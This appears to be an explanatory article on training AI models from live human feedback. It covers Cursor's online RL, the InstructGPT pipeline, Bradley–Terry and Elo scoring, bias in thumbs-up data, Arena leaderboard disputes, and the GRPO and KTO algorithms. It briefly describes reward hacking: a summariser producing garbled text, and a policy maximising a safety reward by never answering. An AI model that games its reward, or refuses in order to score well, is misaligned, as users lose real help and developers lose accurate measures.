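# Reinforcement learning from live human feedback

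## What changes when the feedback is live

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers record which of the model's responses people prefer, then adjust the model to make responses of that kind more likely. They usually gather the judgements before training. With live feedback, people who use, supervise or correct a working system keep supplying judgements, and each update to the model changes the behaviour they judge next.

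Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model this way. The model suggests an edit, and the programmer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a cycle of one and a half to two hours in which the company releases a version of the model and collects these choices for the next training step. The feedback comes from programmers doing their own work rather than from hired raters, and the model may change within hours of a programmer rejecting a suggestion.

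### The standard pipeline

The model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The *reward* is a number that grades a response. People are too slow and expensive to grade everything a policy writes during training, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict what people would prefer, and use its output as the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used at most 60,000 human labels for two million training episodes.

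Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described what became the standard recipe. With a team of 40 contractors they turned GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, into InstructGPT in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
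3. The policy answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. No person judged anything at this stage.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. If developers collect all the judgements before the third stage and do not change them afterwards, the method is fixed-dataset RLHF.

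The third stage does not simply maximise the reward. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, write the goal as finding the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,a)]-\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt drawn from the distribution $d_0$, $a$ is a response, and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the policy's probability distribution over responses to $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, so the first term is the average reward $r(x,a)$ of the policy's responses. In practice $r$ is the reward model's estimate. The second term is the KL penalty, which compares the policy with a reference policy $\pi_0$, normally the model as it stood after the first stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average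 of $\log[\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)]$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy gives more probability to responses that were unlikely under $\pi_0$. The positive number $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues give the optimal policy, which makes each response's probability proportional to $\pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\eta}$. If two responses are equally likely under $\pi_0$ and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as often as the other when $\eta=1$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\eta=0.1$.

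A reward model is only trustworthy on text like the text it learned from. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one of two reasons for the penalty, the other being that it stops the policy from settling on a single kind of output. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, gives an example of a policy optimising too hard. A man had asked Reddit whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in swearing. This is *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. Reward hacking doesn't always produce gibberish. Xiong and colleagues point out that a policy can maximise a "safety reward" by never answering.

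### From a frozen dataset to constant updating

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) distinguishes the two settings by which policy generates the responses that people judge. With a fixed dataset, every response comes from the starting policy $\pi_0$, so nothing the model learns can change the data. When collection continues, the responses in round $t$ come from $\pi_t$, which was trained on the feedback from the previous $t-1$ rounds.

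Real systems fall between those two descriptions. InstructGPT is close to the frozen end. Ouyang and colleagues remark that their second and third stages can be repeated indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from the first-stage models. Iterated RLHF is further along. People judge the newest model, developers retrain the reward model and then the policy, and the round starts again. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes this from the "sequential" case, where the policy changes after every comparison. Developers work in large batches because each update of a language model is expensive. Cursor's products fall between the iterated and sequential cases. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) as often as every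 five hours.

Live feedback can change who judges the model's outputs as well as how often the model changes. Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* ranks feedback by quality, with paid comments on a model's outputs first, signals that ordinary users leave behind second, and slow changes in users' own behaviour last. Quantity rises as quality falls, so a company that moves towards live feedback usually gets many more judgements, of lower quality.

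### The data follow the model

The clearest benefit of live collection is that people judge the current model's responses. Data from the version of the model that developers are about to update are *on-policy*, and data from older or other models are *off-policy*. A reward model trained only on off-policy responses has to score text unlike its training data, and its scores are least accurate where the policy is being optimized most strongly for reward.

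In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with the company's models and choose the better of two responses at each turn. The resulting reward models became less reliable as scores rose, and the team suspected that the data contained too few good responses. Their KL penalty was so small (a coefficient of 0.001) that they thought it might be unnecessary, so it did little to keep the policy from producing responses that the reward model scored unreliably. They had crowdworkers chat with the best current policy, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy from scratch. They did this roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons. They deployed several versions of the policy at once to keep the new data varied,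 because reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of things a policy will write.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but those models had also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two policies with identical settings. One learned from 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses. The other learned from the same number, split evenly between the original model, the weekly models, and rejection sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixed data. This is good evidence that it helps to collect comparisons of better and fresher responses, but weaker evidence for the weekly loop itself, because rejection sampling supplied a third of the mixture and no run tested the mixture without it. The crowdworkers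 probably also improved over the project, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

Ziegler and colleagues had earlier compared fixed and continuing collection at equal numbers of labels. For summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained with continuing collection on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). Continuing collection made no difference for simple changes of style. Labellers also preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the Reddit posts, but the policy was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences are easy to check and usually true, so labellers in a hurry liked them. Fresh judgements can correct a reward model that predicts labellers badly, but if it already predicts them well and they are taking shortcuts, more judgements of the same kind only reinforce those shortcuts.

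### People react to a moving system

When feedback is live, the people giving it adapt as the model changes, whereas the judgements in a frozen dataset stay fixed. Ziegler and colleagues at first asked for ratings from 1 to 10 and found that the scores drifted because labellers adjusted to the changing policy's outputs, so a 7 late in training did not mean what it had at the start. Asking labellers to compare outputs avoids some of this drift, though Bai and colleagues suspected that their crowdworkers' expectations had also shifted after weeks with better models.

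The model can also change who gives it feedback. Interconnects describes a hypothetical company that tunes its email subject lines automatically. Most customers like emojis, so the system adds them, which annoys some of the most loyal customers. If they leave, the company stops receiving their objections, and the next update is based on feedback that favors emojis even more. This is a *feedback loop*, in which the model's outputs shape the feedback used to train its next version. Such a loop can help or harm depending on what it amplifies, and Bai's weekly rounds were a useful one.

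### Errors reach real users

One night, a bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy still wrote fluent English but was now trained to produce whatever people rated lowest, which under the labelling instructions was sexually explicit text. By the time the researchers woke up, training had finished and the model produced nothing else. No customers were using that model, but a live product has to release new versions to users to collect data, so its users are exposed to such mistakes. Cursor tests each new checkpoint before release because an update can make the model worse in unexpected ways.

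Even without bugs, a policy has to try different actions to find out which work better, and some will be poor. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stresses how tightly this limits experimentation when the system deals with people, as in health apps that decide when to send a prompt. A run of poor choices can harm or burden users, or lead them to delete the app, which also ends data collection.

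Labellers' mistakes also affect the model. Ziegler and colleagues found that by the time they identified a careless labeller, they had often already trained the reward model on some of that person's answers.

### What live feedback is not

Much of the confusion arises because papers define "online" differently. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it for any training on responses sampled from the current policy, including ordinary RLHF, where a frozen reward model scores the responses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reserves it for collecting new human preferences during training. Consistent with this narrower sense, Xiong and colleagues call PPO against a fixed reward model "offline". Stiennon and colleagues also used "offline" for their own procedure, which alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining, whereas Bai and colleagues called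 a similar arrangement "online" and warned that their usage was unconventional.

A safer test of live feedback is whether new human judgements reach the weights, not whether training is on-policy. PPO with a frozen reward model learns from on-policy responses but receives no live feedback. A company that stores a year of thumbs-up clicks and trains its next model on them has live feedback, though nearly all of it is off-policy.

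Many AI agents ask for approval before they delete a file or send a message. The answer applies only to that action. Unless the developer keeps the answer and trains on it, the policy will be just as likely to propose the same action next time.

A chatbot's memory does not count either. If the system records that a user likes short answers and adds that note to later prompts, its behaviour changes but its weights do not. Deleting the note undoes the change, which never affects other users. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, though. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) allow that one could treat the prompt's contents as part of a learner's internal state, and they leave open whether a finite prompt can hold enough to learn from rewards.

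### How the field moved away from live feedback and back

Live feedback is older than the fixed datasets. In the late 2000s, a method called TAMER let people teach simple agents by pressing buttons as they watched, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour while it was still training. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2019, retraining the reward model 19 times within a single run and pausing whenever labels ran short. Although collecting labels during training had produced better summaries, they recommended collecting them in batches instead, because the software was complicated, a fault in any part stopped the whole process, and quality control could not keep pace. Stiennon and colleagues collected in batches the next year. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) likewise describes RLHF as a naturally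 online problem that became an offline one because of cost.

The return to live feedback began in 2022 with Anthropic's weekly retraining. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) described two rounds of deploying an agent, collecting feedback and retraining, starting from 55,000 episodes with people. The rounds covered a single task, building towers. Recommender systems were already further along. Interconnects quotes ByteDance engineers describing a system that keeps training after deployment, so that users' reactions change what it shows them almost immediately. Since 2025, companies such as Cursor have done something comparable with language models in products that people use for work.

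### Whether deployed systems should keep learning

Behdin and colleagues make the general case that deployed systems should keep learning, rather than being trained, frozen, and retrained only when performance has visibly dropped. Their claim covers what they call measurable deployment, in which the system cannot reach an optimal policy but keeps receiving a reward signal. This excludes a checkers program that has solved the game, since it has nothing left to learn. Most deployed systems do have more to learn, they argue, because the world around them keeps changing. The system's own actions change it, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes, and so do outside factors such as seasons, markets and worn parts. The people in charge also revise their goals, and situations arise that no finite training phase contained. If no policy within reach is best in all these circumstances, the best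 learner never stops learning, and one that does stop performs worse than it could until the next retraining.

Their main commercial examples are Cursor's autocomplete and the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began updating how it matches drivers to riders based on the outcomes of live matches. Lyft credits the change with millions of extra rides and more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. These are real successes, but neither comparison, as Behdin and colleagues report it, tests continuous learning against equally frequent retraining under human control, which is the alternative a cautious company would consider.

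The case for human control is that testers can examine a fixed policy for as long as they like, list its failures, and know that users will get the version they tested. Behdin and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that a frozen policy in a changing world either degrades or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. This reply works against someone who would never update the policy, but it is much weaker against someone who would update often and inspect every version first. Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate way to learn, but they object that people, rather than the system, decide when and how it happens. Gazi and colleagues consider that same human role critical. In their scheme, a system learns while deployed, and people then analyse the data and revise the algorithm before the next deployment begins.

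Much of the disagreement is about the reward. Behdin and colleagues limit their thesis to trustworthy signals, and they consider click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates reliable. A company can measure these accurately, but higher numbers do not necessarily mean that users are better served, and a system that updates itself every few hours leaves people little time to check.

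## Turning feedback into a score

A reward has to be a number, but people rarely react to a working system with numbers. They pick one of two answers, rewrite a sentence, complain, or say nothing. Developers have to convert these reactions into a score before the policy can learn from them, and every conversion involves guessing why people reacted as they did.

### What people supply

| Form | Cost to the operator | How often it arrives | What it leaves unclear |
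|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | Reading both | Only when the product shows two | Whether either was any good |
| Rating on a scale | Reading one and keeping a standard in mind | Mostly on request | What a "4" means to this person today |
| Emoji or thumb | One click | After a small share of responses | Whether it was for the facts, the tone or a joke |
| Follow-up message | A sentence, often one the person would write anyway | In most longer conversations | Whether it corrects a mistake or adds a new wish |
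| Edit | Doing part of the work | Often, if the person needs the draft | Whether the original was wrong or just not to their taste |
| Takeover of control | Constant attention, then fast action | Rarely, once a system works tolerably | Which earlier action was at fault, and whether anything would have gone wrong |
| Silence | Nothing | After most responses | Almost everything |

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, which carry little information. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that each comparison supplies a single bit, and that a person who sees two bad behaviours can call them equal but cannot say that both are bad. They cite an earlier experiment in which people found rating less mentally demanding than comparing.

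People's rating standards shift, as Ziegler's labellers showed. Kharyal and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using only the order of the ratings. Their method takes one behaviour from each rating class, ranks the behaviours by predicted reward, and penalises the squared gap between each behaviour's rank and its rating. The classes can also change during training, so that raters have several grades of bad early on, when most behaviour is bad, and these later merge into one. Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions that minimise the penalty are exactly those that agree with the raters' ordering, but the proof assumes that raters make no mistakes.

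A developer can also turn an edit or a takeover into a comparison by treating the person's version as the winner and the system's as the loser. The winner is then off-policy because it came from a person, and the policy may never produce anything like it.

Arena, a website where the public compares AI models, reported in June 2026 that its users had held over 700 million conversations and cast over 82 million votes. That is about 12 votes per 100 conversations, although parts of the site don't offer a vote. Many people visit Arena to judge models, so an ordinary product would probably get fewer votes per conversation.

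### Bradley–Terry: from choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns choices between pairs into one score per item. It follows from an assumption about odds. Suppose people prefer response A to B by two to one, and B to C by three to one. The model assumes that they prefer A to C by six to one, so that odds multiply along a chain. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Pick any response as a reference, and let the score $s_i$ be the log of the odds that people prefer response $i$ to it. The log-odds of $i$ against $j$ are then $s_i-s_j$, and solving for the probability gives

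$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}=\sigma(s_i-s_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The best-fitting scores are those that make the actual votes most probable. Multiplying the probabilities of all the votes and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss to minimise, where $w$ is the winner of each vote and $l$ the loser:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma(s_w-s_l).$$

A reward model uses the same loss, with its output $r(x,a)$ in place of $s$. If it scores the winner one point above the loser, the predicted probability of that vote is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the winner one point below the loser, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

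The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to all of those scores changes nothing, so a high score means that a response is better than the alternatives, but it may still not be good enough to send. The multiplication rule can also fail. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences.

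### Elo: one vote at a time

Elo ratings, which come from chess, update after every result instead of waiting for a full fit. For a single vote, the derivative of the loss with respect to the winner's score is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model had given to that result. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ therefore raises the winner's score by $\alpha(1-p)$ and lowers the loser's by the same amount. Elo does exactly this in different units. Its scale makes a gap of 400 points equal to odds of ten to one:

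$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},\qquad R_A\leftarrow R_A+K(S_A-E_A).$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings, $E_A$ is A's expected score, $S_A$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if A loses, and the step size $K$ equals $400\alpha/\ln 10$.

When a model rated 1200 is compared with one rated 1000, its expected score is $1/(1+10^{-0.5})=0.76$. With $K=16$, a loss changes its rating by $16\times(0-0.76)$, lowering it about 12 points to 1188, and the winner rises to 1012. A win would add less than 4 points to the higher-rated model's rating. If that model does win 76% of the time, its small gains and larger losses cancel out, and its rating stays near 1200.

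A larger step makes the rating follow changes faster but also makes it noisier. If the opponents' ratings stay fixed and the odds are near those above, $K=16$ halves a small rating error in about 41 matches, and the rating fluctuates randomly with a standard deviation of about 37 points. $K=4$ lowers the standard deviation to about 19 points but takes about 165 matches to halve the error. If the policy changes every few hours, a rating updated in small steps can mostly reflect earlier checkpoints.

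Ratings move when the voters change as well as when the models do. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Arena led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, found that the share of English prompts on the site fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. A large $K$ would have shifted the ratings towards the newer voters' preferences and given earlier votes less weight, even if no model had changed.

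The order of the votes affects Elo scores, but there is little reason for it to if the models' weights are fixed. Arena started with Elo and switched to a Bradley–Terry fit, which ignores order. Researchers at the University of Michigan found in *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) that four common ranking methods can give different results on the same votes. When conditions change, one compromise is to refit to all the data but give older data less weight, as Arena does in its ranking of AI agents.

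### Reactions, and the lack of them

Many products have a heart or thumbs-up button, and most of the data it generates consist of people not pressing it. The usual approach is to train a classifier. Let $y$ be 1 if the operator reacted to response $a$ in context $x$, and 0 if not. The classifier outputs a probability $q(x,a)$, and training minimises the average of

$$-\big[y\log q(x,a)+(1-y)\log(1-q(x,a))\big].$$

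With enough data, $q$ approaches the share of operators who would react, and developers can use it as the reward. Meta has trained a reward model of this kind on chatbot users' reactions.

The share who react is not the share who are satisfied. If only satisfied people press the button, then

$$P(\text{react}\mid x,a)=P(\text{satisfied}\mid x,a)\times c(x,a),$$

where $c$ is the fraction of satisfied people who bother. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a response satisfies 900 of 1,000 people and 2% of those react. The data then contain 18 positives and 982 zeros, and 882 of the zeros came from satisfied people. As verdicts on quality, those labels are mostly wrong. The ranking can survive all the same: a response that satisfies 500 people gets 10 reactions, so it still scores lower.

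The ranking can be wrong when $c$ varies. Suppose satisfied people react to 5% of jokes but only 1% of tax advice. A joke that satisfies 40% of readers gets a score of 2%, and a tax answer that satisfies 90% gets 0.9%. Differences in $c$ between prompts do limited harm because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. Differences between responses to the same prompt do more. If a joke at the end of a tax answer makes satisfied readers more likely to click, the classifier will score that answer higher and training will teach the policy to add jokes, even if the advice gets no better.

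Developers may discard most of the zeros because positives are so rare. Discarding them at random doesn't change the ranking, since keeping one zero in ten, for example, adds $\log 10$, about 2.3, to every response's log-odds. Keeping only data from people who have reacted before makes each missing reaction more informative, but the score then describes people who click often.

Adding a thumbs-down button doesn't solve the problem, because people still choose whether to vote. Let $Y$ be 1 for a satisfied person and 0 for a dissatisfied one, and let $p$ be each person's probability of voting. The average vote is then

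$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\text{voted}]=\mathbb{E}[Y]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,p)}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

The second term is the selection bias. It is zero only if satisfaction and the tendency to vote are uncorrelated, and adding users does not shrink it. In another invented example, 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 2% of the satisfied users vote, compared with 10% of the dissatisfied. That gives 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, so the approval rate is 44%, although 80% of users are satisfied. If half of the dissatisfied users then leave, the approval rate rises to 62% even though no response has improved.

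Dividing each vote by the probability that the user would vote recovers the true numbers here, since $16/0.02=800$ and $20/0.10=200$. A developer knows such probabilities when it sets them itself, for instance by choosing at random which model a visitor sees. But it can only estimate the probability that an annoyed customer clicks a button, perhaps by asking a random sample of silent users, who may not answer.

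The definition of a score can also introduce selection. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two cases from its agent ranking. Until 30 September 2026, a score called Steerability measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got things right the first time earned nothing. Until 12 October, another score counted how many turns an agent took to recover from a failed command, which left out sessions in which no command failed. For the first score, Arena now uses every turn it can judge, and for the second, it counts failures per command. It reported that many models shifted on the second score as a result.

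### Several signals at once

The simplest way to combine signals is a weighted average, and the weights can decide which response the policy learns to give. Take two responses to the same prompt, again with invented scores:

| Weight on accuracy | Response A (approval 0.80, accuracy 0.60) | Response B (approval 0.65, accuracy 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.78 |

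B scores higher than A once accuracy gets more than a third of the weight. Changing the weight can have a large effect on the policy. If both responses are equally likely under the reference policy and the KL penalty has strength $\eta=0.05$, the optimal policy gives A about twice as often as B when accuracy gets 25% of the weight, and B more than four times as often as A when it gets 50%.

The right weights also depend on how widely each signal varies. If accuracy ranges from 0.85 to 0.90 and approval ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, then under equal weights approval can change the total fourteen times as much as accuracy can.

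Arena faced this problem in July 2026, when it added fact-checking to its rankings as an optional setting. Search agents estimate the probability that each checkable claim in a response is true, and the response with the higher average wins by a margin that depends on the gap. Arena rescales these results so that they vary as much as human votes do, then fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to both, with 25% of the weight on facts by default. A response with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. A refusal to answer therefore never loses the factual comparison, so Arena relies on human votes to penalize refusals.

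Most of the models that people liked best lost points as the weight on facts rose. OpenAI and Grok models tended to hold steady or gain, while Anthropic and Google models tended to hold steady or lose. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 fell sharply. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between the preference and factuality scores, so its choice of a 25% weight is a judgement about what makes a response good.

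### Arena, a score kept by public vote

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes its basic procedure. A visitor asks a question, two anonymous models answer, the visitor votes, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed don't count.

The present ratings come from a Bradley–Terry fit with several corrections. Arena gives less weight to common kinds of battle, so that heavily sampled models don't dominate. It limits repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and drops conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to. Since September 2025 it has also excluded people with statistically odd voting patterns. LMArena's published code, *Arena-Rank*, can add terms for features such as style to the difference $s_i-s_j$ in the fit, so that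 a model's score doesn't include the effect of its formatting. In May 2026 Arena added a term to the fit for voters' tendency to favour the model on the left, and another for the advantage a model has when it comes from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of a conversation.

Each score has a 95% confidence interval, and Arena shows the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow beside each model's rank. Since July 2026, Arena has also used a reward model it trained on human votes to give new models a provisional score. The reward model generates votes until enough people have voted.

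None of this corrects for who uses Arena. Singh and colleagues note that its users skew towards developers, and that a public sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer.

Singh and colleagues' main complaint was that companies could test many versions of a model anonymously, see the scores, and publish only the version they chose. By prompting anonymous models to identify themselves, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena complained that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised its public entry to please human voters.

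Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical, because the top score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere vision model twice and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points.

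LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed an earlier figure of 100 points, which came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. In its own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the intervals around 1052 and 1069 overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but noise causes the bias. With intervals of about ±21 points, the best of 20 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

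Much of the dispute over the size of the bias is about whether the variants really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, argues that the simulation mixed luck with real differences in quality, and that a benchmark is meant to help a company find its best model. It adds that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive. Adding as many new votes as old ones does halve the bias, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing, from dozens of variants, the one that best suits Arena's voters. Willison objected that Arena's first replies didn't address this point, and that hiding the discarded scores deprives everyone else of useful information.

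Private tests also give companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data on the site. To test how much such data help, they fine-tuned a small model on three mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. Going from none to 70% raised its win rate against a Llama model from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that an AI judge, not people, decides the winners on ArenaHard. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can get better at Arena's kind of prompt without becoming more knowledgeable, but it doesn't show how much the model's rating would rise among human voters.

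Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every tested variant's score permanently, to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time, and to list the models it retires. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. Since September 2025, it has also marked the scores of models tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. It has not adopted the other two proposals. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies may test as many variants as the site can handle and receive the results privately. Arena also gives them conversations from those tests to help them improve their models, so visitors' feedback can shape future models as well as rankings.

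## Turning a score into a changed model

Once feedback has become a score, a training algorithm uses it to adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Researchers developed many of the current algorithms on maths and coding problems, where a program can grade many attempts at the same problem within seconds. A live user normally sees one response, and may react hours later or not at all.

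### The policy-gradient step

Most of these algorithms estimate which way to move the weights $\theta$ so that the average reward rises fastest. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, write this direction, the *policy gradient*, as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,a)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big].$$

The average runs over prompts $x$ and the current policy's responses $a$. The last factor is the direction that makes response $a$ more likely. The number in front of it, the *advantage*, is the response's reward minus a *baseline* $b(x)$, which is roughly the reward the trainer expected on that prompt. The update makes responses with rewards above the baseline more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

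Subtracting a baseline removes noise. It leaves the average direction unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses must still add up to one. Suppose a policy picks answer A or B with equal probability, A scores 10 and B scores 9, and the policy's only weight is the log-odds of picking A. Without a baseline, trying A pushes the weight up by 5 and trying B pushes it down by 4.5. The average push is 0.25 upwards, which is correct, but each trial moves the weight about twenty times as far. With a baseline of 9.5, either trial pushes the weight up by 0.25.

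PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, estimates the baseline with a second network, the *critic*, which is typically as large as the policy. PPO also limits each update. For every token (the word or word fragment a model produces in one step), it divides the new probability by the old one and stops moving the probability further from its old value once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.28.

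### Many attempts at a task, or only one

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) does without the critic. The model answers the same prompt $G$ times, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four attempts succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, the success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

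A group of one response always has this problem, since its average is that response's score. A product could generate seven more responses to the same message, but the user wouldn't have judged them, so a reward model would have to score them. The update would then depend mostly on its estimates.

Xu and Ding replace the group with a running estimate $\hat v(x)$ of how well the policy does on each prompt. After every attempt they move it a little towards the new result, $\hat v\leftarrow\hat v+\alpha(r-\hat v)$, and they discount old results faster when the policy has changed a lot. On five hard maths benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than one trained with GRPO. But the estimate is only useful if the same prompt comes back, which rarely happens with questions such as one about somebody's own spreadsheet.

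A trainer can instead use the average reward of a whole batch of different prompts as the baseline. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this at Nvidia. With 128 attempts per update, they compared one attempt at each of 128 problems with four attempts at each of 32. Single attempts scored 0.43 points higher on average over 30 evaluations on competition maths, but groups of four scored 0.22 points higher over the last seven. Both gaps are smaller than the typical change of about 0.8 points from one checkpoint to the next, so giving up groups caused no measurable loss.

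Those problems had answers that a program could check. When people give the scores, a batch average also mixes scores from generous and harsh users, so a decent response to a harsh user will often score below it. Such errors cancel out over many responses, but they make each update noisier.

Negative feedback was essential in the same work. When Hu and colleagues dropped the failed attempts and trained only on successes, a model learning to solve maths problems with a Python tool stopped calling the tool. Its accuracy was 9.8%, compared with 36.2% when training included the failures.

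### KTO: learning from separate good and bad labels

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) is another way to learn from single reactions. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. KTO needs only a prompt, a response and a label of good or bad. Its main alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), also works without a separate reward model but needs a better and a worse response to the same prompt.

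KTO first measures how much more likely a response has become since training began, $r_\theta=\log[\pi_\theta(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)]$. The loss for one labelled response is then

$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(r_\theta-z_0))] & \text{if the label is good,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r_\theta))] & \text{if the label is bad.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model, $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss levels off, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the two kinds of label. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it with little computation by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt. If the policy makes responses more likely indiscriminately, $z_0$ rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so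 the policy has to learn what was good about the labelled response in particular.

Suppose $\beta=0.1$, $z_0=2$, both weights are 1, and the log-probability of a response has risen by 10. The loss is $1-\sigma(0.8)=0.31$ if the label is good and 0.69 if it is bad. The update moves the response's log-probability up or down with a strength of $\beta\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.021 in both cases. If the log-probability has risen by 60, the strength drops to 0.0003 for either label. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because a label that strongly contradicts the policy may be a mistake. But it also means that KTO barely corrects a response that has become much more likely, even when a complaint about it is right.

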